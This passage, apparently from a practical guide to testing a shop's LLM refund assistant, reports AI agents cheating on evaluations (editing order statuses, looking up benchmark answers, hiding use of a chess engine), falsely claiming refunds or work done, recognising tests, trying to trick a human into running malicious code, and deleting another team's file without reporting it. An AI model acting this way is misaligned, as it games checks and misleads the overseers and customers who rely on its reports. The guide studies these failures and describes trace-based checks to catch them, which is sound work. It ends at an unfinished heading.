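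The objection is also right that a remedy can go too far. FIGS scores sycophancy separately from whether a reply properly acknowledges the user's feelings and choices. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its acknowledgment failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. All eight models became colder to some degree, which a team measuring only sycophancy would have missed.

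A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth did better. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 24.9%, and in all four models tested, failures of acknowledgement were no more common than with the ordinary prompt. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it does show that an assistant can be accurate without being rude.

The shop also needs test cases in which the insistent customer is right, like the one who says she has a hundred nights to return a mattress. A stricter prompt could make the assistant refuse her more firmly. Every model in FIGS changed its position when the user supplied good evidence, but she may have no evidence except her word.

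How much this matters depends on how many customers state the policy correctly. Suppose 500 customers a month misstate it and 1,500 state it correctly, and a stricter prompt raises accuracy from 70% to 90% for the first group but lowers it from 95% to 80% for the second. The shop's score on the sycophancy test would rise by 20 points, even though the new prompt would prevent 100 wrong answers a month and cause 225 new ones.

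## Why testing misses deception and cheating

Testers can catch a sycophantic answer by comparing it with the returns policy, but they cannot catch a false refund confirmation that way. Several faults can also cause a model to write "I have issued your $60 refund" when no refund was issued, and each needs a different fix.

### Four ways to get a false confirmation

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that it has refunded her $60, but the money never arrives. The refund tool may have reported success before the bank rejected the payment an hour later. In that case, the assistant made an honest mistake, because its reply matched all the information it had received.

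If the tool timed out, or the assistant never called it, the reply is a false report of work done.

An assistant can also pass a test without doing the task. Say the shop's golden set counts a refund case as passed when the order's status reads "refunded", and the assistant has a tool for editing order statuses. It could pass by changing the status without issuing the refund. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. It uses the term without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

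Finally, the assistant might mislead someone in pursuit of a goal. If its system prompt tells it to limit handovers to staff, it might announce a refund to end a difficult conversation. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more serious example from a British safety test, in which the agents' unauthorised actions included trying to trick a human into running malicious code.

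| What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The trace shows a successful refund call, and the payment failed afterwards |
| False report of work done | The trace shows no refund call, or one that failed |
| Passing a test without doing the task | The test's own check passes, but no money has moved |
| Misleading someone in pursuit of a goal | The false statement becomes more common when it would serve the goal, with everything else unchanged |

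The shop can collect the last kind of evidence by experiment, for example by forcing 200 timeouts with the handover instruction in the system prompt and 200 without it. If the assistant falsely confirms 40 refunds with the instruction and 10 without, the instruction is causing most of the 40, and the engineers can reword it without settling what the model intended.

Asking the assistant what it did may not reveal cheating. When AISI questioned models that had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases the reasoning did mention it, and the model went ahead anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried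 it out.

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to demonstrate "your ability" at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and the model used the engine in none of 5 runs. Five runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The model had probably interpreted a vague rule broadly. Its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse, because anyone reading only the final output would have been misled under either interpretation.

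Deployers have clearly encountered honest mistakes, and nothing suggests that the wrong answers at Air Canada and Aesthetify were anything else. The largest collection of evidence on cheating in live use is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which contains 3,607 public reports from users of AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering, and a report could have several labels. It rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from sites popular with programmers, so coding agents are probably over-represented. None of the published categories is specific to false claims that work is finished.

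*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived somebody. In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR chose which incidents to include in the collection, and 18 of them came from its own capability tests, so these counts don't show how often such incidents happen in live products. The evidence that agents mislead people to reach a goal still comes largely from tests.

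### Grading only the final text

An assistant might tell a customer it has issued a refund when it never called the refund tool. In one such conversation, the trace shows the customer's message about a broken kettle, a call that retrieves her order ($60, delivered twelve days ago), and a search that finds the returns policy, followed directly by the reply, "I'm sorry about the kettle. I have issued your $60 refund."

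An LLM judge that receives only the conversation and the policy will check whether the order qualifies, the amount is right and the tone is sympathetic. The reply meets all three criteria, so the judge passes it.

A more capable judge wouldn't help, because a false confirmation can have exactly the same wording as a true one. If the judge passes 96% of true confirmations, it will also pass 96% of false ones, which gives it a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.04. The correction for a judge's errors divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero here, so calibration can't recover the true rate.

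The same thing happens when the graded output is software. Red Hat, which sells tools for building and testing agents, describes a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent requests the documentation and gets a "not found" error. It then writes a plausible patch from what it learned in training, without retrying the request or reporting the error. The patch makes the test pass by hiding the symptom without fixing the cause. A grader that checks only the result would pass the agent, but the trace shows that the agent never read the documentation.

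### Matching each claim to the trace

The shop can check the assistant's statements about its own actions in four steps.

1. A program, or a small language model, lists every action the reply claims to have completed. For each one it records the type of action, the order number and the amount.
2. Code searches the trace for a call to the matching tool, with the same order number and amount, made before the assistant sent the reply.
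3. Code reads what the tool returned. A timeout or an error does not support the claim.
4. Once payments have had time to go through, code looks for the refund in the payment records.

The results for a claimed refund of $60 might look like this.

| Refund call in the trace | Payment records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | $60 paid | True report |
| Succeeded | Nothing paid | Honest mistake, caused by the payment software |
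| Timed out | Nothing paid | False report |
| Timed out | $60 paid | Unsupported report that happened to be true |
| None | Nothing paid | False report |
| Succeeded for $16 | $16 paid | Wrong amount reported |

A check of the payment records alone would pass the fourth row, because a payment can go through even if the tool times out before answering. But the assistant had no way to know whether the payment had gone through, and it will write the same message when a payment has failed. The shop should therefore count this row as a failure.

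The log has to come from the software that runs the tools. If the model writes a summary of what it did and the shop checks the reply against that summary, both can contain the same false statement.

Suppose the assistant announces 10,000 refunds a month, 100 of them falsely, and the first step recognises 97% of announcements regardless of wording. The check will then find about 97 of the false ones. If it also wrongly flags one in 200 true announcements, staff will have about 50 more to read, and they can read all 147 in about five hours. The judge given only the text would catch about 4 of the 100 false announcements and reject nearly 400 true ones.

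In practice the program may do worse on false confirmations than on true ones if the assistant words the false ones more vaguely. For example, "That's all sorted for you" names no action, but the customer will still expect her money. Staff can look for such phrases in conversations where the refund tool timed out.

Several kinds of fault would still get through:

- The assistant refunds a coat that arrived forty-five days ago and says so. The report is true, but the refund breaks the policy.
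- The assistant pays a refund without first opening the order record. The customer gets her money and the reply is accurate. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes skipped verification steps like this among its shortcuts, and across 13 models the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% to 13.9%.
- The assistant claims to have "checked carefully". The trace can show that it fetched the policy page, but not that the page had any influence on the answer.
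- The assistant changes something and doesn't mention it. A check that starts from claims has nothing to look up.

To catch the last fault, testers can run the check in reverse. Code lists every change the assistant made to the shop's records, then checks whether the task called for each change and whether the reply disclosed it. To catch a skipped step, code can require an order lookup before every refund. Neither check would catch the mattress answer, which makes no claim about an action.

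An LLM judge could read the whole trace in place of these rules, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. A judge detected the unambiguous cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges reading agents' logs could barely separate false reports of success from true ones. The tasks and judges differed, but a judge can see an answer written into a program, whereas a missing refund call leaves nothing in the trace to see. For the refund assistant, plain code is cheaper and more dependable.

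### How often agents cheat

Cheating can inflate the test scores a business uses to justify a release, and an agent that cheats in testing may take the same shortcuts in a customer's account.

AISI measured cheating on security exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. An automated monitor reviewed each run for rule violations. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, often by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for it. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers trained them. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates may be higher.

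*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how far cheating can distort a score. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three different prompts, and the security company Dreadnode, which published the work, audited each of the 1,518 traces. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of ability. Earlier, NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. The two studies cover different models and count different things, and NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases, so a low rate may reflect the limits of the search as much as the models' behavior.

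The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest anti-cheating prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often under at least one of the prompts meant to prevent it. A business that adds such an instruction therefore needs to measure its effect on the model it uses.

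The most recent comparison, which covers more ordinary work, is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The reverse check would catch a deletion like this. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site East Money, gives several of the figures below.

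| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. Small differences near the top are less certain, because there are only 25 scenarios, however often Gray Swan repeats them. For example, a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

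The shop can't multiply these rates by its 50,000 conversations, since the refund assistant has different tools and fewer opportunities for shortcuts. The table is more useful as a warning about replacing models. The cheating rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ by more than fifty points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated over three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A shop that moves to a cheaper or older model from the same maker could see a large increase in cheating that its accuracy tests don't reveal. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in attention to the subject.

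### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to live use if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not it mentions the difference. Researchers measure it in two ways. *Spoken* awareness is the share of test runs in which the model mentions, unasked, that it might be in a test. *Prompted* awareness is how accurately the model tells tests from real use when asked.

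Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured both while studying whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, all older than the models in Gray Swan's table.

A second model ran each test, playing the user and supplying the results of tool calls. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the work involved, whether the model was helping to change or replace itself, and whether it worked alone. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, the second model could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

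The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the researchers reviewed a subset of these by hand and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. The two newer Claude models openly refused many tasks, usually because they objected to the aim of the research.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is little evidence that it didn't suspect a test. The Claude models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, so their figures don't show how often they believed they were being tested.

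To measure prompted awareness, the researchers showed the Claude models pairs of records, one from AISI staff's real use of a coding assistant and one from a simulation, and asked which was the test. When the simulation copied the staff's ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the simulation contained an opportunity for sabotage, the models identified it far more reliably, often because the situation seemed unusually sensitive.

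Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model recognising a test from its environment, such as implausible tool results, and recognising it from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first, but a test of catastrophic behaviour will tend to look like a test. The refund shop has an advantage over a safety institute here, because broken kettles and failed payment calls happen every week and a task based on them needn't look suspicious. The shop mainly has to avoid customers called "Test User", order numbers such as 00001 and tools that return placeholder text.

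### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, or it may mention the test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. The case study can't establish which is true. The researchers' more realistic simulation reduced mentions of being tested, but they found no sabotage, so they couldn't compare whether awareness of the test affected it.

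Counting runs doesn't show whether recognising a test makes models behave better, either. If models behave better in the runs where they mention a test, the scenario could be responsible for both, because a crude trap is easy to recognise and easy to refuse.

To isolate the effect of test awareness, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), which the case study cites. They adjusted the internal activity of several open models to make them more or less likely to treat a prompt as a test. This changed the models' safety behaviour, including how often they complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Test awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

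A model's awareness that it is being tested can also lead it to cheat. MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, describes an example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Anthropic discovered in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. It could not have looked them up without first recognising the test.

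A deployer usually can't adjust a model's internal activity, but it can vary how artificial a test looks. The shop might force the same 100 timeouts twice, once with placeholder names and order numbers and once with realistic ones. Suppose the assistant falsely confirms 4 refunds in the artificial version and 12 in the realistic one (the figures are invented). If 2 cases fail in both versions, 10 fail only in the realistic version and 2 only in the artificial one. By McNemar's test, there would be about a 4% chance of a split at least that uneven if the test's appearance made no difference.

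A worse result on realistic data than on placeholder data would be moderate evidence that the artificial test overstates how well the assistant behaves. The model might not have been aware of the test, because it could handle placeholder data differently for some other reason. Either way, the shop should base its release decision on the realistic figure. Replaying real conversations with a new model can make a test even more realistic.

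### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing for deception has stopped at least one major release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

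After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. The Astra decision put that promise into practice, and it required a standard that the company was willing to enforce on a product it had already scheduled. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table.

Every business that would have built on GPT-6.1 Astra benefited from that decision without running its own tests, but each will still have to test whichever model it uses with its own tools.

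### Whether a narrow feature needs these tests

A shopkeeper could reasonably doubt that this concerns her. Her refund assistant has a few tools and a $100 limit, and it does no research that it could sabotage. The UK case study found no sabotage even in scenarios designed to invite it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI noted that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but it had not yet seen evidence of them attempting this spontaneously. METR found that no agent in the incidents it collected had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

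This is a good reason for a small business not to run its own sabotage tests or measure evaluation awareness in detail, but a poor reason to skip checks for false reports. A model with no hidden goal can still produce a false report if a tool call fails and the model writes the sentence that usually comes next. METR's finding also helps only businesses that monitor what their agents do, and in VentureBeat's June survey about half monitored only speed, cost and completed requests.

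Even a help-page assistant with no tools can make a false report. If it writes "I've passed this on to our returns team" but has no way to pass anything on, the statement is untrue. Checking for this doesn't require a trace, because every claim such an assistant makes to have completed an action is false. At the refund shop, 100 false confirmations a month at $60 each would leave customers waiting for $6,000, and an engineer could probably write the matching check in a few days.

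The more an agent can change, the stronger the case for more testing. AISI reports that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. In VentureBeat's surveys, many organisations let low-risk agents change live systems without human review, or were working towards doing so. If the shop let its assistant edit orders, issue credit or buy replacement stock, the assistant would have more ways to reach a target without doing the work. The reverse check of every changed record would then be essential.

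Agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A business whose agents share a record of past work should therefore remove cheated attempts from it, since agents can still copy attempts that are only marked as rejected.

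## When live use moves away from the tested cases

The shop may test its refund assistant thoroughly for sycophancy and false reports, then find a few months later that the test results no longer match what customers get. Distribution drift can start with the customers, the shop or the model maker. The table lists five changes, with rough estimates of how long each would take to notice.

| What changes | Routine most likely to notice | How late |
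|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about new things | Comparing live topics with the golden set | About a week, if the topic list has a place for them |
| Customers spread a request over more messages | Test cases with several messages | Before release if the set has such cases, otherwise perhaps months |
| The shop changes its policies or documents | Rerunning the set, with new answers, after each edit | The same day, or whenever a customer complains |
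| The model maker changes the model or how it runs | Rerunning the set on a schedule | A day for a severe fault, weeks for a slight one |
| The shop edits its prompt or tools | Rerunning the set before the edit goes live | Before release, unless the fault needs a condition the set lacks |

### An old score and a new product

Suppose the shop adds six questions about its new mattresses to its 300-case golden set, so that they make up 2% of the cases. The assistant gets 60% of mattress questions right and 95% of all others. Its expected score on the set is

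0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%.

The mattresses sell well, and questions about them grow to 20% of conversations. The assistant answers each kind of question exactly as well as before, but its live accuracy is now

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%.

Rerunning the golden set will still give about 94.3%, so at 50,000 conversations a month, the shop would expect 2,850 wrong answers but get 6,000. Drawing on its work on leaked passwords, GitHub also warns that cases that rarely appear in a benchmark can become common causes of failure in live use.

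The shop can correct the estimate by reweighting its existing results. If sₖ is the share of live conversations about topic k, and aₖ is the assistant's accuracy on the test cases for that topic, the estimated live accuracy is

A = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ.

In this example, each mattress case counts ten times (20% divided by 2%) and every other case about 0.82 times (80% divided by 98%), which brings the estimate down to 88%.

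The new estimate is much less precise because a fifth of it depends on six answers. Its margin of error is about ±8 points, compared with ±2.6 for the original score. If the shop wrote another 94 mattress cases, the margin would fall below ±3.

Reweighting can't help if the set contains no mattress cases, because there is no accuracy figure to weight. It also gives the wrong answer if the live shares are wrong. For example, if the software that sorts conversations by topic files a quarter of the mattress questions under general returns, the mattress share will look like 15% and the estimate will be 89.8%. The test cases for a topic also have to resemble what customers ask about it. If all six cases are about the hundred-night trial, but most customers want to know whether they can return a stained mattress, the assistant's real accuracy on mattresses could be far from 60%.

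### Noticing new questions

To detect a change in what customers ask, the shop can compare each topic's share of live conversations, sₖ, with its share of the golden set, gₖ. A simple measure of the overall difference is

D = ½ (|s₁ − g₁| + |s₂ − g₂| + … + |sₙ − gₙ|).

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no topics in common. In the mattress example it is ½ × (0.18 + 0.18), or 0.18. Comparing each week with the one before gives an early warning. The shop has about 11,500 conversations a week, so chance alone would rarely move a 2% share by more than 0.3 percentage points. A rise to 3% would stand out within a week.

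But D measures only how much the questions have changed. If the assistant had been 99% accurate on the growing product, D would still have been 0.18, but live accuracy would have risen from 95.1% to 95.8%. D can also stay at zero while answers get worse. If the shop cuts its return period to twenty-one days and the search keeps fetching the old page, customers will ask the same questions as before and get wrong answers. A topic alarm is therefore a reason to read some conversations and write new test cases, but it doesn't show that the assistant has got worse.

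If the shop wrote its list of topics before it sold mattresses, these questions would fall under "returns", where they would be easy to miss. The shop can do without a list by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding is a numerical representation of a text, computed by a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The shop can measure how far each customer's message is from the nearest test case and watch for a rise in the share of distant messages.

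This works well for a new subject, such as a customer asking how to assemble a bed frame. It may do badly with mattress returns, because "Can I return my mattress after forty days?" differs by one word from "Can I return my coat after forty days?" and will probably have a similar embedding, even though the right answers are opposite. A more reliable safeguard is to have whoever adds a product with its own returns terms tell the person in charge of the golden set, who can then write the cases before the first customer asks.

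### Requests spread over several messages

Golden sets often contain complete questions, but customers tend to supply the facts bit by bit. A customer might ask whether she can return an item, then mention that it arrived forty days ago, and then that it is a mattress.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters when a user spreads an instruction over several messages. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. For example, a problem about how long a boy needs to make sixty snowballs became five messages, one of which added that two snowballs melt every fifteen minutes. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. With 15 models and ten runs of each instruction, the experiment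 produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Laban and colleagues found that models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came whole. Rewording explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces together in one message kept 95% of their original score. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled. A tester who ran each conversation once could easily see a good run and miss the problem. The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer after the user supplied new facts.

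In a smaller experiment with two models and 31 instructions, reliability fell sharply when the information was split across two messages instead of one, and splitting it further made little difference. The shop can therefore learn a good deal from test conversations of two or three messages.

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found that the average loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause larger losses.

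*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who twice added a detail, twice corrected one, and twice moved to a related task. The final request was always the original benchmark question, so the researchers could grade the last answer without a judge. The table gives the results for GPT 5.5.

| Task | Questions | Asked all at once | After six changes |
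|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200 | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80% | 71% |
| Research by searching | 100 | 65% | 57% |
| Repairing software | 50 | 86% | 80% |

The arithmetic result is striking because the problems are at primary-school level. The fall in software repair is only three tasks out of 50 and could be chance. On the same repair tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but it ran out of tool calls, so Tack and colleagues might have recorded a smaller fall with a higher limit.

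The refund assistant also has to search the policy pages during the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models and seven search methods in 1.5 million simulated conversations, using 750 questions that each needed facts from more than one document. Answer quality was 11.7% lower on average when the clues arrived one at a time, and 16.3% lower when the search used only the latest message instead of all the user's messages. At the shop, a search using only the message "it arrived forty days ago" could not find the mattress page.

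Scores on complete questions poorly predicted how much a system's scores would drop in conversation. The best search method had the largest drop. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4 points, while the smaller Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. Better search would not remove the whole loss, because even when the system had found every document it needed, its answers scored 11.6 points lower in conversation than in response to a single question.

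All these experiments used simulated users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients. Across 238 conversations, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may have caused only part of this fall. The simulations are artificial, but they are better evidence of cause because they compare the same question in both forms. Together, the simulations and the patient data strongly suggest that testing with complete, single questions overestimates live accuracy, although the size of the gap at any one business is uncertain.

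In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three older models on much longer conversations of constant difficulty. The models had to track changing facts, such as the stock in a warehouse, over 100 messages. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first twenty messages. Measures of logical coherence and of agreement between repeated answers fell far less, and repeated answers became more alike in wording. A model with the wrong stock figure could still reason consistently from it. Şenol also tried five standard methods for detecting drift, but none gave a dependable early warning across models. An LLM judge that checks whether the assistant sounds coherent would probably miss such errors too.

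Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. That fits the finding that the best runs lose relatively little. If this explanation is right, a deployer can address the problem without waiting for a better model.

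Some remedies have partly worked. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the earlier facts with each new message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. For some of the search methods that Handa and Azad tested, restating the facts closed the gap. In Şenol's experiment, replacing the transcript with a correct summary of the current facts kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. A separate program wrote those summaries without error, so a summary written by a model would help less. The refund assistant's software could similarly keep the item, order number and delivery date in a short record and pass it to the model with each message.

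The shop can measure its own gap by running each test case twice, once as a complete question and once split over three messages. Suppose the assistant scores 95% on the complete questions and 80% on the split ones. If a fifth of customers spread their facts over several messages, live accuracy is 92%. If that share grows to half, perhaps because the shop moves its chat to a phone app, accuracy falls to 87.5% even though customers are asking the same questions. Accuracy can fall further when customers dispute correct answers, because a sycophantic assistant may change its answer to agree with them.

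### Edits to documents, prompts and tools

The shop's own edits are the easiest changes to test, because it knows when it makes them. But if the assistant searches a stored copy of the shop's pages, it may keep giving the old policy after a page changes. If that copy updates once a week, an edit made just after an update won't reach the assistant for seven days. The shop has about 11,500 conversations in that time, so if one in ten depends on the changed rule, the assistant will give about 1,150 customers the old one. An outdated reference answer would match the assistant's outdated reply and hide the fault, so someone has to put the new answer in the golden set before editing the page, then rerun the affected cases straight afterwards.

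An edit to the system prompt can affect every conversation. Datadog estimates that system prompts made up 69% of the text its customers' software sent to models in March 2026.

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from edits of this kind. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that the models themselves did not cause them. Anthropic had changed the software and instructions around the models, as any deployer might. The changes affected Claude Code, the company's desktop product Cowork and its kit for building agents, but not the interface businesses use to call the models directly. A shop's assistant might therefore have been affected if it was built with the kit, but not if it called the model directly.

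According to Anthropic, one of those changes, an instruction to write shorter replies, damaged coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each edit separately might not have revealed the damage. GitHub changes one major thing at a time, but afterwards it also tests a new prompt and a new model together, which is the only way customers use them.

InfoQ reports that Anthropic's usual tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop. The shop's set of 300 cases would be too small to detect a similar one. It would need about 1,800 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. The shop will still catch edits that do serious damage, but several small declines could add up before anyone noticed.

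### Changes by the model maker

A model can change while its name stays the same. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, so a newer version may be better or worse at any particular task.

The server faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 show that answers can get worse even when the model stays the same. One fault, which lasted thirty days, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic explains that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests would probably go there too. Some users therefore had one bad answer after another, while most had none. The effect depended on where a business bought access. The misrouted share of requests to the model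 peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text, and they added a temporary fix. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the fix, believing they had solved the underlying problem. But the fix had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely pieces. Whether the shortcut failed depended on how many requests the computer was handling together and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

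Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores varied too much for a small decline to stand out. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different computers, so users' reports did not suggest a single cause. The company did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with a change it made that day to how it shared work among its servers. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Before that, a release test could pass on one set of servers while customers' requests went to another.

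Such faults still occur. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the company's service for businesses. The first notice gave no cause and did not specify whether answers had got worse or only slower. The shop could subscribe to these notices and rerun its golden set whenever one appeared. In August 2025 that would have been too late, because the provider did not yet know about the fault.

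The shop therefore needs to rerun the same cases on a schedule, through the same service its customers use. A single daily run can miss a slight fault, as it probably would have in early August 2025. Combining two weeks of runs would make such a fault clearer, but the shop would have to wait two weeks for the result. Simple checks on live replies can find some faults sooner. One of the 2025 faults put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a few lines of code could have checked every conversation for them.

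Model makers also withdraw old models. Datadog found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' records in March 2026, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Businesses that wait for a withdrawal notice have to test a replacement before a deadline. GitHub recommends testing new models regularly, because a stronger one may do better with a simpler prompt. It also warns that an upgrade can improve results for one category of case and worsen them for another. The shop should compare the old and new models topic by topic and weight the results by each topic's share of live use.

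An LLM judge's average score on live conversations can in principle reveal any of the five changes, because it covers the questions customers ask. But with the typical lenient judge from the student-feedback study, the mattress problem would lower the score only from 94.8% to 93.5%, even though true accuracy had fallen by more than six points. With 11,500 conversations a week, a fall of 1.3 points is too large to be chance, so the shop should investigate it even though it looks trivial on a chart. If the judge has only the general returns page, it may pass nearly all the wrong mattress answers, and the score may not fall.

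The score can also move because the judge's model has changed. To check, the shop can have the judge regrade the same few hundred old answers every week. If the grades have shifted, the judge is at least part of the cause. If they haven't, staff should look at the new conversations, starting with the topics that have grown fastest.

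## Checking the tests themselves: replayed conversations and planted faults

If the refund assistant passes every test, either it works well or the tests are weak, and the score alone doesn't show which. Before releasing a new version, the shop can replay real conversations through it to find problems that customers would otherwise find later. This covers questions nobody thought to put in the golden set. The shop can also plant faults in the assistant and count how many the tests catch.

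### Replaying real conversations

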